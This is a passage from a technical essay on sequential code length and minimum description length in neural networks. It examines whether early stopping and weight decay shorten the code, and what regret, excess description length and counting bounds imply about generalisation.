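The code length includes bits for both the data and the model. In the worked example, some of the plain learner's 450 bits encode label noise that no model could have predicted. To isolate the model's share, one has to subtract the bits needed to encode the labels if the receiver already had a trained model, and researchers disagree about which loss to use to calculate that number.

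The regret is the code length minus the final network's total loss on the training labels. Blier and Ollivier interpret the regret as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data. If the final training loss is 0.20 bits per label for the plain learner and 0.25 for the regularised one, their regrets over 1,000 labels are 450 − 200 = 250 bits and 403 − 250 = 153 bits.

Donoway and colleagues subtract the final network's loss on test data instead and call the result excess description length. They compare it with surplus description length, an earlier measure by Whitney and colleagues that subtracts the lowest loss any model of that type could achieve. The next table adds invented values for these losses.

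| Loss subtracted | Plain, loss per label | Regularised, loss per label | Plain, bits left | Regularised, bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training loss (regret) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 250 | 153 |
| Final test loss (excess) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 170 | 143 |
| Lowest achievable loss (surplus) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 230 | 183 |

The regularised learner does better on all three measures here, by 97, 27 and 47 bits respectively. Surplus description length always ranks learners of the same type by their code length, because it subtracts the same number from each code length. It is hard to use because the lowest achievable loss is usually unknown.

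Regret has a different weakness, which is that a regulariser can lower it just by fitting the training labels less well. The regularised learner's regret is 97 bits lower, but 50 of those bits come from its higher training loss and only 47 from its shorter code. In the extreme case, a learner that always predicts 50/50 has a code length and a training loss of 1,000 bits each, so its regret is zero. Regret can even be negative if the final network fits the data worse than the earlier ones predicted it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, found negative regret in three CIFAR-100 runs that combined small networks with very strong weight decay and had a training accuracy below 25%.

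Regret counts everything a network's weights have stored, including memorised labels, while excess description length counts only what helps with prediction. A network that memorises 1,000 random binary labels has a code length of at least about 1,000 bits and a training loss near zero, so its regret is about 1,000 bits. Its excess description length is about zero if its test loss stays at chance, because it has learned nothing that applies to new data.

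If training continues far past the best stopping point, the two measures move in opposite directions. Suppose the plain learner's final training run continues until its training loss is zero and its test loss has risen to 0.5 bits per label. The regret rises from 250 to 450 bits, while the excess description length falls from 170 to −50. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess description length cannot be negative if no training update raises the expected loss on new data, and they list training well past the early stopping point as one way to violate that condition.

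The two measures differ by n times the generalisation gap, which is test loss minus training loss. In the table, this difference is 80 bits for the plain learner and 10 bits for the regularised one. Some of the correlation that Yang and colleagues report between regret and the generalisation gap (discussed in the next section) therefore follows from the definition.

Marty and colleagues subtract what they call the asymptotic loss from the code length. Their formula defines this as the final network's loss on the same labels, so the result equals the regret. But when they estimate complexity from a learning curve, they use the loss on new data at the end of the curve, as Donoway and colleagues do. The two versions agree only when there are enough examples for the generalisation gap to close.

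The curve method can also compare networks from different points in the sequence. If the plain learner stops after 400 labels, the area under its loss curve and above its current loss of 0.30 is 70 + 40 + 40 = 150 bits. After all 1,000 labels, the area above 0.28 is 170 bits. Training on the last 600 labels adds 20 bits to the model and saves 0.02 bits on every future label, so the more complex network shortens the total code only if there are more than 1,000 labels to encode.

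### What the regret is proved to bound

It seems natural to treat the regret as the description length of the trained network, but every bit in a sequential code describes a label, not a weight. Yang and colleagues set out to prove a connection. They hold the inputs fixed and imagine drawing the labels repeatedly from their true probabilities and training on each draw. This gives a probability distribution over trained weights, and therefore a code in which weights that training often produces have short codewords. Under one condition, they prove that

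E[regret] ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) + KL(P ‖ Q).

Here θ is the trained weights, X the inputs and Y the labels, and H is entropy, the average number of bits in an ideal code. The first two terms add up to the expected description length of the weights. If the seed is fixed, H(θ | X, Y) is zero because the data then determine the weights. If training is random, this term is the number of bits the receiver gets back in a bits-back code. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities P and the sequential predictions Q, which cannot be negative.

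The proof starts from the regret, which is log₂ of a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the final network gives to all the training labels, and the denominator is the probability that the successive networks gave to them. By the condition, the numerator is at least as large as the probability that these were the training labels, given the inputs and the final weights, so replacing it with that probability cannot raise the ratio. Bayes' rule then splits the new ratio into a part that describes the weights and a part that compares P with Q, and averaging gives the theorem.

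In the worked example, the plain learner's final network gives its training labels a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The condition is that somebody who knew the inputs, the weights and the training procedure could not give those labels a higher probability. Yang and colleagues cannot check this directly for real networks, but they expect it to hold when the network fits its data almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. They expect it to fail when the network underfits or memorises so thoroughly that the weights reveal the labels.

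The condition seems doubtful for exact weights. Changing one label usually changes at least the last digits of some weights, so someone with unlimited computing power could retrain on every possible set of labels and see which one reproduces the weights. The condition is more plausible if the weights are rounded so coarsely that many sets of labels give the same rounded weights.

A second limitation, which matters more for Occam's razor, is that the code for the weights relies on the true label probabilities, which the receiver does not have. If every image has exactly one correct label, the labels cannot vary once the inputs are fixed, and training with a fixed seed always gives the same weights. Describing them then takes zero bits, however complicated the rule they compute. (In this case the condition also requires a training loss of exactly zero.) The description length in the theorem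 therefore measures how much information the weights contain about the random part of the labels.

The last term, KL(P ‖ Q), is the expected number of extra bits a learner needs because it has to find the rule instead of knowing the true probabilities from the start. The term is smaller for learners that find the rule faster. If two learners have the same final training loss, any difference in their expected regret comes entirely from this term. The theorem bounds memorised noise, but it does not prove that a learner with a shorter sequential code ends up with simpler weights.

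### Choosing when to stop without breaking the code

Early stopping needs validation examples, and in a sequential code the receiver must already have their labels, either from earlier in the message or from a separate validation set. To encode labels 401 to 1,000 in the worked example, both sides could train on 360 of the first 400 labels and use the other 40 to decide when to stop. If the sender instead stopped when the loss on labels 401 to 1,000 was lowest, the receiver could not repeat the training run, and the total would no longer be a code length. The sender can still use later labels to choose the stopping time if the message includes that choice, as in Blier and Ollivier's last experiment.

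Validation is least reliable at the start of the sequence, where the two learners differ most, because the validation set is so small there. With 100 labels, a 10% validation set has ten examples. The settings of the stopping rule are also part of the learner, so comparing code lengths obtained under different settings means comparing different learners. Marty and colleagues stop after three epochs without an improvement of at least 0.0005, while Elmoznino and colleagues wait ten epochs for an improvement of 0.001.

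### Retraining, replay and calibration

Each training run can start from new random weights or from the previous network's weights (a warm start). A warm start takes less compute, but networks trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it often generalise worse than networks trained on all of it from scratch.

Bornschein and colleagues tested three ways of training the network: retraining it from scratch at each block, fine-tuning the previous network at each block, and updating it after every small batch while replaying earlier examples. They ran 250 random settings per method on most datasets and compared the shortest code each method achieved at each level of computation. Replay gave the shortest code in almost every comparison. The exception was CIFAR-100 with a very large computing budget, where retraining from scratch gave a shorter code, apparently because it avoids the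 warm-start problem.

Random access to a very large dataset is slow, so Bornschein and colleagues also designed a faster form of replay. Several pointers read through the past data in order, and each occasionally jumps back to the beginning. After t examples, a jump probability of 1/t makes every earlier example about equally likely to be replayed.

Well-calibrated probabilities also shorten the code. Suppose a network predicts 90% of binary labels correctly but always gives its prediction a probability of 99%. Each label then takes 0.68 bits on average, compared with 0.47 if the network gave a probability of 90%. Bornschein and colleagues correct such miscalibration with a temperature, a single number that makes all the predictions more or less confident. When they retrain from scratch, they fit the temperature on 10% of the labels already sent. With replay, they use each new batch first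 to measure the code length, then to adjust the temperature, and finally to train the weights.

These changes, with a few other training techniques, reduced the code for MNIST from about 4,000 to 3,000 bits and the code for CIFAR-10 from about 45,000 to 32,000 bits. (These figures are converted from the paper's natural-log units.) Adjusting the temperature does not change which class the network assigns the highest probability. A regulariser that makes a network less confident could likewise shorten the code without simplifying the network's decision rule, so it is worth calibrating both learners before comparing them.

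Replay also changes the learner being measured. On CIFAR-100, one network had a test error of 32.0% after sequential training with replay and 28.1% after ordinary training on the full dataset. Retraining from scratch is a better way to measure how weight decay affects ordinary training, if there is enough compute.

### Computing cost and the order of the data

The computation needed to measure sequential code length depends mainly on how closely the blocks are spaced. Blier and Ollivier retrained on CIFAR-10 each time the number of labels doubled, from 10 to 40,960. One epoch of every run adds up to about 82,000 examples, 1.6 times as many as one epoch on the full 50,000. Yang and colleagues used 40 blocks, with warm starts and fewer epochs for the smaller ones, which comes to about six times the computation of a single full run. A CIFAR-100 run typically took them 8 to 16 hours on one A100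 graphics processor. Marty and colleagues, who retrained from scratch and repeated each run, describe the computation required as extreme and limited their experiments to small networks and images.

Donoway and colleagues use a version that takes much less compute. They add up the loss on each batch, measured just before the network first trains on it, and ordinary training computes these losses anyway. But the total covers only the first pass through the data, so we can learn little from it about early stopping in a network that trains for many passes.

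The total can also depend on the order of the examples. For the Bayesian learner with 1,024 rules, every order gives the same total, because the product of its successive predictions is the probability it gave to the whole dataset at the start. For a network trained by gradient descent, different orders can give different totals. If all the cats come before all the dogs, the network will give the first dog a high probability of being a cat, so the correct label will add many bits to the total.

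Random shuffling avoids the worst cases, and Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every learner or averaging over several orders. Marty and colleagues average ten runs on different random subsets when the training set has up to 500 examples, and three runs when it is larger. The average estimates the expected code length over random samples and orders, which is more useful for comparing learners than the exact length for one sequence.

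## Do early stopping and weight decay shorten the code in experiments?

Early stopping and weight decay both shortened the code on a small regression problem, where Elmoznino and colleagues compared sequential code lengths with and without regularisation. Few other experiments measure code length while changing only the stopping rule or the decay coefficient. Most of the evidence from larger networks concerns related quantities such as regret.

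### A direct test on linear regression

Each label in this test was a weighted sum of three inputs plus a constant and Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.04. Elmoznino and colleagues drew the three weights and the constant at random for each dataset. The learner had to find only these four numbers, but the networks had five layers, a width of 64 units and more than 12,000 weights.

The researchers trained all the networks with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, in batches of 64, and averaged the results over 15 random seeds. The early-stopping version stopped training once the validation loss had not fallen by more than 0.0001 over ten consecutive steps. Two other versions used weight decay, one with a coefficient of 0.05 and the other with 0.005, and trained for 1,000 epochs. The researchers plotted each learner's error on new examples against the number of training examples. The regularised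 learners had less area under their curves, and therefore shorter codes.

The paper presents this result as a graph and doesn't give the totals or the gap at any sample size, so the experiment shows the direction of the difference but not its size.

In theory, most of the saving should come from small samples. A network with 12,000 weights can fit the noise in ten labels exactly. With thousands of labels, the noise largely averages out, and the error of an unregularised network should approach the noise variance, 0.04. A fixed decay coefficient may even do harm with that many labels, because under the Gaussian code for the weights, the right coefficient is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Keeping it constant from 10 examples to 1,000 is equivalent to making the Gaussian ten times narrower, just when there is enough data to determine the weights.

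The early-stopping result also depends on where the validation examples came from. The comparison is fair if they were among the labels already sent. If they were extra, the early-stopped network used more labels than the others, and that alone could explain the saving when the training set has only a handful of examples.

The weight decay was probably an L2 penalty inside Adam rather than decoupled decay, because the paper treats weight decay and L2 penalties as the same thing and names Adam, not AdamW. Decoupled decay would also have hardly changed the predictions. With a coefficient of 0.05, it would shrink the weights by 0.0005% per step. A training set of up to 64 examples gets one step per epoch, so 1,000 epochs would shrink the weights by only 0.5%.

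The unregularised learner also had to stop training at some point, because a sequential code requires a training method with an explicit stopping criterion, as Blier and Ollivier note. If this learner also trained for 1,000 epochs, it took only 1,000 steps on the smallest training sets. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, or about 0.1 in total over 1,000 steps. Longer training might therefore have let the unregularised learner fit more of the noise and widened the gap.

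### From squared error to bits

In regression, Elmoznino and colleagues measure error as mean squared error, which is not a number of bits. Converting it requires a noise model. Suppose the sender encodes each label, rounded to a precision of δ, with a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction. If the Gaussian has variance v and the prediction misses by e, the label takes

log₂(√(2πv)/δ) + e²/(2v ln 2) bits.

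If v stays at the true noise variance of 0.04, each extra 0.01 of mean squared error adds 0.18 bits per label to the code length, so the area under the error curve ranks the learners correctly.

But a fixed v is a poor choice for a network that has seen only a few examples, because its errors are much larger than the noise. The sender and receiver could instead estimate v from labels already sent. If v matches the network's mean squared error E, each label takes ½ log₂ E bits on average, plus a constant. Large errors then add far fewer bits than with a fixed v. This can change the ranking, as in this invented example with 500 labels.

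| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, labels 1–20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean squared error, labels 21–500 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Extra bits if v is always 0.04 | 317 | 0 |
| Extra bits if v matches the error | 0 | 26 |

With a fixed v, learner B has the shorter code because of its first 20 predictions. With a matched v, learner A has the shorter code because its small advantage on the other 480 labels outweighs B's advantage on the first 20. If a regularised learner has a lower error at every sample size, it has the shorter code under both conversions. If the error curves cross, which is likely when the decay coefficient is fixed, the ranking can depend on the noise model.

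### Shorter code and simpler functions

Elmoznino and colleagues conclude from the shorter codes that regularisation is an indirect way to learn simple models, and they suggest using code length to tune it, a proposal examined in a later section. The measurement doesn't establish the first conclusion, because a sequential code gets shorter whenever the learner predicts new labels better. Ridge regression, for example, can shorten the code by shrinking noisy coefficients, even though the fitted rule has as many coefficients as before. Showing that the function has become simpler requires a separate measurement.

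One possible measure of complexity is how much a function depends on combinations of inputs. The function x₁ + x₂ treats each input separately, while in x₁x₂x₃ the effect of each input depends on the other two, which is a three-way interaction. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) reports that networks tend to learn simple functions first, so early stopping reduces the complexity of the final function. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slows the learning of high-order interactions and so strengthens the effect of early stopping. In the same experiments, weight decay could not match the benefit of dropout, because strong decay made training unstable. With a coefficient above 0.2, the networks learned constant functions. A constant function is as simple as possible, but it predicts the labels badly, so encoding them with it takes a long code.

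This is independent evidence that early stopping can favour simple functions, although it comes from different datasets from those used in the code-length test. Nobody seems to have measured both code length and the simplicity of the function on the same regularised networks.

### Learners trained to minimise the code length

The same paper by Elmoznino and colleagues also examines in-context learners, which are trained to minimise the sequential code length directly. An in-context learner is a network, here a transformer, already trained on many datasets of the same kind. It takes the examples of a new dataset as input and predicts the next label without changing its weights. Its training loss on each dataset is the sum of its prediction losses along the sequence, which is exactly the sequential code length of that dataset.

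The researchers compared this learner with ordinary gradient training on three tasks:

- the noisy linear regression described above
- regression on sums of three sine waves
- a version of the game Mastermind, in which the learner sees random guesses at a hidden eight-digit code and predicts how each new guess will score

With few examples, the in-context learner predicted better than gradient training on all three tasks. With more data, gradient training matched it on the regression tasks and did better on Mastermind.

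The gradient-trained network in this comparison already used early stopping, since it trained until its validation loss stopped improving. The result does not compare a regularised learner with an unregularised one, but it suggests that early stopping still leaves the code many bits longer than it could be on small samples. The networks with weight decay from the first experiment also predicted worse than the in-context learner when data were scarce.

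Elmoznino and colleagues attribute the in-context learner's advantage to its compression objective, but prior knowledge may matter just as much. The transformer had already seen many linear rules drawn from the same distribution, whereas each gradient-trained network started from random weights and had to learn that the rule was linear. The code length also leaves out the bits needed to describe the trained transformer, which the receiver would need. GPT-4, which had no special training on Mastermind, did worse at it than a baseline that predicted each score from how often it had already occurred. GPT-4 is an old model, but its failure fits the idea that in-context learning works best on familiar tasks.

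A control experiment better isolates the effect of the training objective by comparing two in-context learners with the same architecture and training datasets. One learned to predict new labels, and the other learned to predict labels already in its input, which rewards only a good fit to the data seen so far. The first predicted better after few examples, but the difference disappeared after many. On the sine-wave task, the gap grew when the inputs had more dimensions.

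They measured simplicity separately by replacing the part of the network that makes predictions with a polynomial whose coefficients the transformer set. They then tested it on noisy linear and cubic data. After 15 examples, the learner trained only to fit past labels relied on higher-degree terms than the true rule, while the one trained on new labels produced simpler curves. An objective that rewards short codes can therefore lead to simpler functions. The paper has no corresponding measurement for early stopping or weight decay.

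Gradient training may have done better on Mastermind partly because the transformer had to summarise all the examples in a vector of 128 numbers before making a prediction. When Elmoznino and colleagues compared several architectures on the game, only a transformer without this bottleneck did well. They also note that an in-context learner must learn in a single pass through the network, while gradient training can continue for as many steps as necessary.

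### Regret in image networks

Yang and colleagues tested whether regret, the sequential code length minus the final network's loss on the same labels, tracks the generalisation gap. They computed the regret for 639 image networks, varying weight decay along with several other settings.

On CIFAR-10, they combined three network depths, three decay coefficients (0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001) and three batch sizes. They trained each of the 27 combinations 20 times, with different seeds and random subsets of 15,000 images, for 540 networks in total. On CIFAR-100, they started from a 34-layer network without decay or dropout and changed one setting at a time. They tried five depths, ten decay coefficients from 0 to 0.01 and 20 dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, with three runs of each, for 99 networks in total.

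The Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, was above 0.9 on both datasets. The next table compares regret with two other measures for CIFAR-10 networks with training accuracy above 85%. The gap can be measured in loss or classification error.

| Measure | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Spearman, loss gap | Spearman, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
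| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Information in the weights and one layer's activations | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Information in the weights alone | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranking of the networks. The figures for the two other measures come from an earlier paper, which used the same grid of settings but a different set of trained networks. Kendall's correlation for the loss gap was 0.68, so in about 84% of pairs, the network with the higher regret also had the larger gap.

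We cannot tell from these correlations whether weight decay shortens the code. As the previous section explained, regret and the loss gap both fall when a regulariser makes the final network fit its training labels less closely, even if the code gets no shorter.

Averaging the code length for each decay coefficient in the CIFAR-10 runs could show whether weight decay shortens the code, because the runs include every coefficient at every depth and batch size. But Yang and colleagues report only correlations across all the runs. On CIFAR-100, more than half the networks differ only in dropout, so the correlation there provides little evidence about decay.

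### When strong decay makes regret negative

Regret can become negative when decay is too strong, as it did for three of the CIFAR-100 networks. Yang and colleagues varied decay only on the 34-layer network, with three runs per coefficient, so these three networks are probably the runs at the largest coefficient, 0.01.

Suppose the earlier networks encoded the 50,000 labels at an average of 4.5 bits each, and the final network's training loss was 4.8 bits per label. The regret would then be −15,000 bits. The final network has seen all the labels, so it should normally fit them better than networks that had to predict them before training on them.

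The number of training steps probably explains why it didn't. With batches of 256, the first network trained for about 40 steps on 250 images, while the last trained for about 39,000 steps on all 50,000. The optimiser used momentum, which repeats part of each update at later steps and here makes the total effect of decay about ten times larger. At the peak learning rate of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.01 then shrinks a weight by about 1% per step, apart from any change due to the loss. Decay could shrink a weight by at most about a third over the first run, but over the last run it could shrink to almost zero any weight that the loss gradient does not keep restoring, so the same coefficient regularises the early networks much less than the later ones.

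These three networks had training accuracies below 25%, so they must have predicted new labels badly too. Strong decay almost certainly lengthened their codes while pushing their regret below zero. The networks also violate the condition of the theorem that relates regret to the description length of the weights, because a negative number cannot be an upper bound on a description length.

### Other measurements of code length

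Blier and Ollivier give the clearest figures for early stopping. They shortened the CIFAR-10 code by 23% by choosing each stopping time with hindsight. There seem to be no equivalent figures for weight decay on images. Bornschein and colleagues included weight decay in their random searches, with coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.1 on CIFAR, but they varied the learning rate and other settings at the same time and reported the best runs.

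They did isolate three other techniques. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability, shortened the CIFAR-10 code by about 1%. Calibrating the probabilities saved 2%. The largest saving, 18% or about 8,500 bits, came from weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each convolutional filter to a mean of zero and a fixed variance. The original size of the weights then no longer affects the function, so small weights are no simpler than large ones.

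A two-part code allows a direct comparison of training with and without an L2 penalty, but only for tiny networks. Abudy and colleagues ran a genetic search in which only weights and biases could change. For that search, the table shows the sum of the bits for the network and the bits for the training strings.

| Task | No penalty | L2 penalty | MDL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 1,910 | 1,797 | 1,668 |
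| a's, b's and c's | 2,215 | 1,928 | 1,723 |
| Parentheses | 1,889 | 1,945 | 1,657 |
| Parentheses and brackets | 3,762 | 3,481 | 2,612 |
| Nested sums | 5,362 | 4,101 | 3,216 |
| Toy English | 4,769 | 3,887 | 2,790 |

The L2 penalty shortened the total on five of the six tasks, by 6% to 24%. The reduction would probably have been larger if Abudy and colleagues had not capped the networks in the search without a penalty at roughly three times the length of the exact solution. Most of those networks ended up close to the cap. The MDL penalty gave the shortest code on every task, as expected, because it penalizes the same bits that are totaled in the table.

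The saving from the L2 penalty disappeared under gradient descent. On the three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could use gradient descent, the total was 1.3% longer, 0.6% shorter and 0.3% longer with the penalty than without it. The likely reason is again that gradient descent's small updates give every weight extra digits, which the penalty does not remove. A genetic search changes the weights by random mutations, so a weight can keep its short fraction, and the penalty can cause the search to reject mutations that make the weight larger.

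Each of these results comes from a single random seed. On toy English, the L2 penalty shortened the total code by 18% in the genetic search, but the network's test loss was slightly higher than without a penalty.

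## Does a simpler solution predict better?

Even if a regulariser leads to shorter descriptions, that helps only if networks with short descriptions also predict new data well. One argument that they do is that few hypotheses have short descriptions, so a hypothesis with a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of all possible examples. The chance that it gets 100 randomly drawn training examples right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a learner chooses among 1,000 such classifiers, the chance that at least one fits all 100 examples is at most 2.7%. If it chooses among a million, about 27 should fit by chance, so a perfect fit is no longer good evidence of a low error rate.

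### A bound from counting

In general, a classifier with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). In a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, at most 2^k codewords have k bits or fewer. The probability that any bad classifier with such a short description fits all the examples is therefore below 2^k · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

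ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the examples and can be described in at most k bits has an error rate no higher than this bound. If each description of L bits is assigned a fraction 2^−L of δ, the same formula holds for all description lengths at once, with each classifier's own length in place of k. These fractions of δ add up to at most δ.

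A classifier that makes some mistakes on the training data has a weaker guarantee. Its error rate exceeds its training error by at most √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). The table shows both bounds for δ = 0.01.

| Description | Examples | Highest error rate, perfect fit | Largest excess over training error, imperfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10,000 | 0.7% | 6 points |
| 1,000 bits | 10,000 | 7% | 19 points |
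| 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 69% | 59 points |
| 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 6 points |

The proof requires choosing the code before seeing the data, but the code doesn't have to give short descriptions to functions that people would call simple. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. If a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, most people would guess f(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same data and maps 0 to 9. The first function is one of 361 of the form ax + b, and the second is one of 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Because the classes are the same size, choosing either one in advance gives the same counting bound. The bound limits overfitting but gives no reason to expect either class to contain a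 function that fits.

### Bounds from weight norm and regret

Musat applies the counting argument to looped transformers, using the code that takes about N log₂ N bits for a squared norm of N units, plus smaller terms. For 10,000 units, the main term alone is 133,000 bits. For a perfect fit, the bound on the error rate is roughly this number divided by the number of examples, so it falls below 100% only with more than 133,000 examples. (Including the factor ln 2, which Musat omits, would lower this figure to about 92,000.) CIFAR-10 has fewer examples than either figure. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% would take at least 1.3 million examples. If the network makes training mistakes, guaranteeing an error rate within 10 percentage points of its training error would take 13 million.

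If the weights are multiples of 0.01, a single weight of 1 reaches this norm, although it takes only a few bits to write down. Musat's bound also holds for the L1 norm, in which the same weight is 100 units, or about 660 bits. The squared norm that weight decay reduces therefore gives a much looser guarantee here.

Yang and colleagues derive a bound from regret. They start from a theorem by Blum and Langford about randomly splitting data into *m* training examples and *n* test examples. Suppose a network makes *a* mistakes on the training set and *b* on the test set. If the *a* + *b* mistakes were fixed before the split, a random split would rarely put nearly all of them in the test set. The theorem therefore rules out any *b* for which the probability of at least *b* mistakes landing in the test set is below a threshold. This threshold is lower for networks with longer descriptions.

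In practice, the network depends on which examples were used for training. Yang and colleagues deal with this by making the description specify the split as well as the weights. If S is the number of possible splits and R the expected regret, the threshold becomes

δ/(2S) · 2^(−2R/δ).

This threshold is too low to rule out any number of test mistakes. Suppose every test prediction is wrong, so b = n. At least one of the S equally likely splits puts n of the a + n mistakes in the test set, so this outcome has probability at least 1/S, which is above the threshold of at most δ/(2S). The theorem therefore guarantees only that a network makes at most n mistakes on n test examples, whatever its regret.

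Twenty examples, for instance, can be split into ten for training and ten for testing in 184,756 ways. The probability that ten mistakes all land in the test set, leaving none in the training set, is 1 in 184,756. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is at most 1 in 7.4 million.

The paper's second bound, for training with random choices, also includes the bits for the split, and these alone make it too weak to rule out an error on every test example. Removing them would not make the first bound useful, because that bound also multiplies the regret by 2/δ, which is 40 for δ = 0.05. The theorems do not explain the correlation above 0.9 between regret and the generalisation gap on CIFAR, which is an empirical result that does not depend on them.

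### Explaining generalisation or assuming it

The counting argument also cannot explain why some networks fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well (benign interpolation). Suppose 20% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, each replaced by one of the other nine classes at random. Describing a model that reproduces all the labels almost certainly takes at least 67,800 bits, because the description must include the noise. The bound on the model's error rate is then 94% or more, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. Early stopping can allow a shorter description by leaving many of the wrong labels unfitted.

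In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that networks able to fit random labels still predicted well when trained on real ones. They did so even without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, although accuracy was slightly lower. Neither a small model class nor explicit regularisation could therefore explain the good predictions. Many researchers responded that training must find a simple network among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation assumes something about the data instead of explaining why a simple network should predict well.

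The counting bound seems to fill this gap, since it applies to individual models with short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under a code chosen in advance, and whether they are depends on the problem. This seems right, but the bound is still useful, because anyone who finds a short description that fits many independent examples can rely on it without assuming that the world is simple. They need that assumption only to expect that such a description exists, which they can test by looking for one.

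One possible reason for real data to have short descriptions is that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this too strong an assumption to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns easier to find. Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider more limited claims about particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding. Teney and colleagues report that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for data in tables. If such claims are the best available, the case for weight decay or early stopping has to be made separately for each kind of data.

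### The case for universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues look for a justification that covers every kind of data. They begin with the "no free lunch" result that no learner can do better than chance on average over all possible functions. In the example with the numbers 0 to 18, 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible values at 0 occurs in the same number of them. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because predicting the next problem from past ones is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty.

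Evolution doesn't remove the difficulty either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute a random function and survive a day only if they give the right answer to that day's input. If the original population contained all functions equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so the population must favor some functions from the start for survivors to predict well.

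Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, favors short programs by giving each program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. It predicts with the weighted mixture of all programs. The mixture assigns any dataset at least 2^−L times the probability that an L-bit program assigns it, so encoding the data with the mixture takes at most L bits more than with that program. If a 1,000-bit program predicts well, the mixture needs at most 1,000 more bits than that program, however large the dataset is.

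Program lengths still depend on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure program length relative to all the information a learner can already access. On a computer with internet access, for example, a short command can produce the text of *Hamlet*. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by at most the number of bits of information its program adds about the data beyond what was already accessible. No predictor a learner could realistically have written would therefore do much better, although this does not guarantee accurate predictions.

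No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that computable approximations lose the property that made it attractive. The argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that for any computable predictor of bits, we can construct a sequence it predicts badly by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then needs at least one bit to encode each bit of the sequence, while another program can predict the whole sequence correctly by running the predictor and choosing bits in the same way.

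Sterkenburg also points out that every predictor corresponds to some code, so every predictor favours what is "simple" under that code. Advice to prefer simplicity therefore gives no guidance until someone specifies the code.

Mingard and colleagues provide some evidence about which code suits neural networks. They gave networks random weights and recorded which true-or-false functions the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression algorithm could describe briefly came up exponentially more often. Ebtekar and colleagues see results like this as early signs that networks approximate universal induction, though they say it remains open whether the bias extends to all short programs. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but only a starting point, because the question of which data suit that bias remains.

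For early stopping and weight decay, Sterkenburg's position seems more convincing. The universal guarantee applies to a mixture of all programs, and nobody has shown that a larger decay coefficient or a shorter training run brings a network closer to that mixture. Each regulariser is a particular bias, and we need experiments to find out where it helps.

### When "simple" means "quickly learned"

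Another objection is circularity, which is more serious when simplicity is measured by sequential code length. If "simple" means quickly learned, as it does for Marty and colleagues, it is circular to say that networks learn a rule from few examples because it is simple. It is also partly circular to say that learners with short codes predict well, since the code length is the sum of their prediction losses.

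One way to avoid this circularity is to measure simplicity in one setting and use it to predict what happens in another. Marty and colleagues measure how quickly a network learns each of several features when no other feature is informative, then predict which one a new network will use when several are available. That prediction can fail, so it is not true by definition. But both measurements use the same kind of network and optimiser, so they cannot explain why this combination learns one feature more easily than another. Explaining that would require an independent measure of simplicity, such as the size of a compressed file.

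### When the simplest predictor is a shortcut

A feature can be simple and predictive in the training data but fail elsewhere, like the background in the example of land and water birds. The theory of Marty and colleagues also predicts how many training examples it takes before a learner switches from a simple model to a more predictive one:

N\* = (difference in model bits) / (difference in bits per label).

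The researchers tested this with handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was at least 5. The images contained up to three kinds of clue: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark in the last column of pixels. Each image came from one of two environments, which linked colours to labels in opposite ways.

In the first experiment, one environment supplied three quarters of the images, so colour alone predicted 75% of the labels. Encoding the labels with the colour rule takes 0.81 bits per label. Shape was harder to learn but predicted every label. Suppose the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe, while the shape rule takes 2,200 bits and then 0.11 bits per label (these three numbers are invented). The shape rule takes 2,100 more bits to describe but saves 0.70 bits per label, so the shorter total description switches from colour to shape at 3,000 images.

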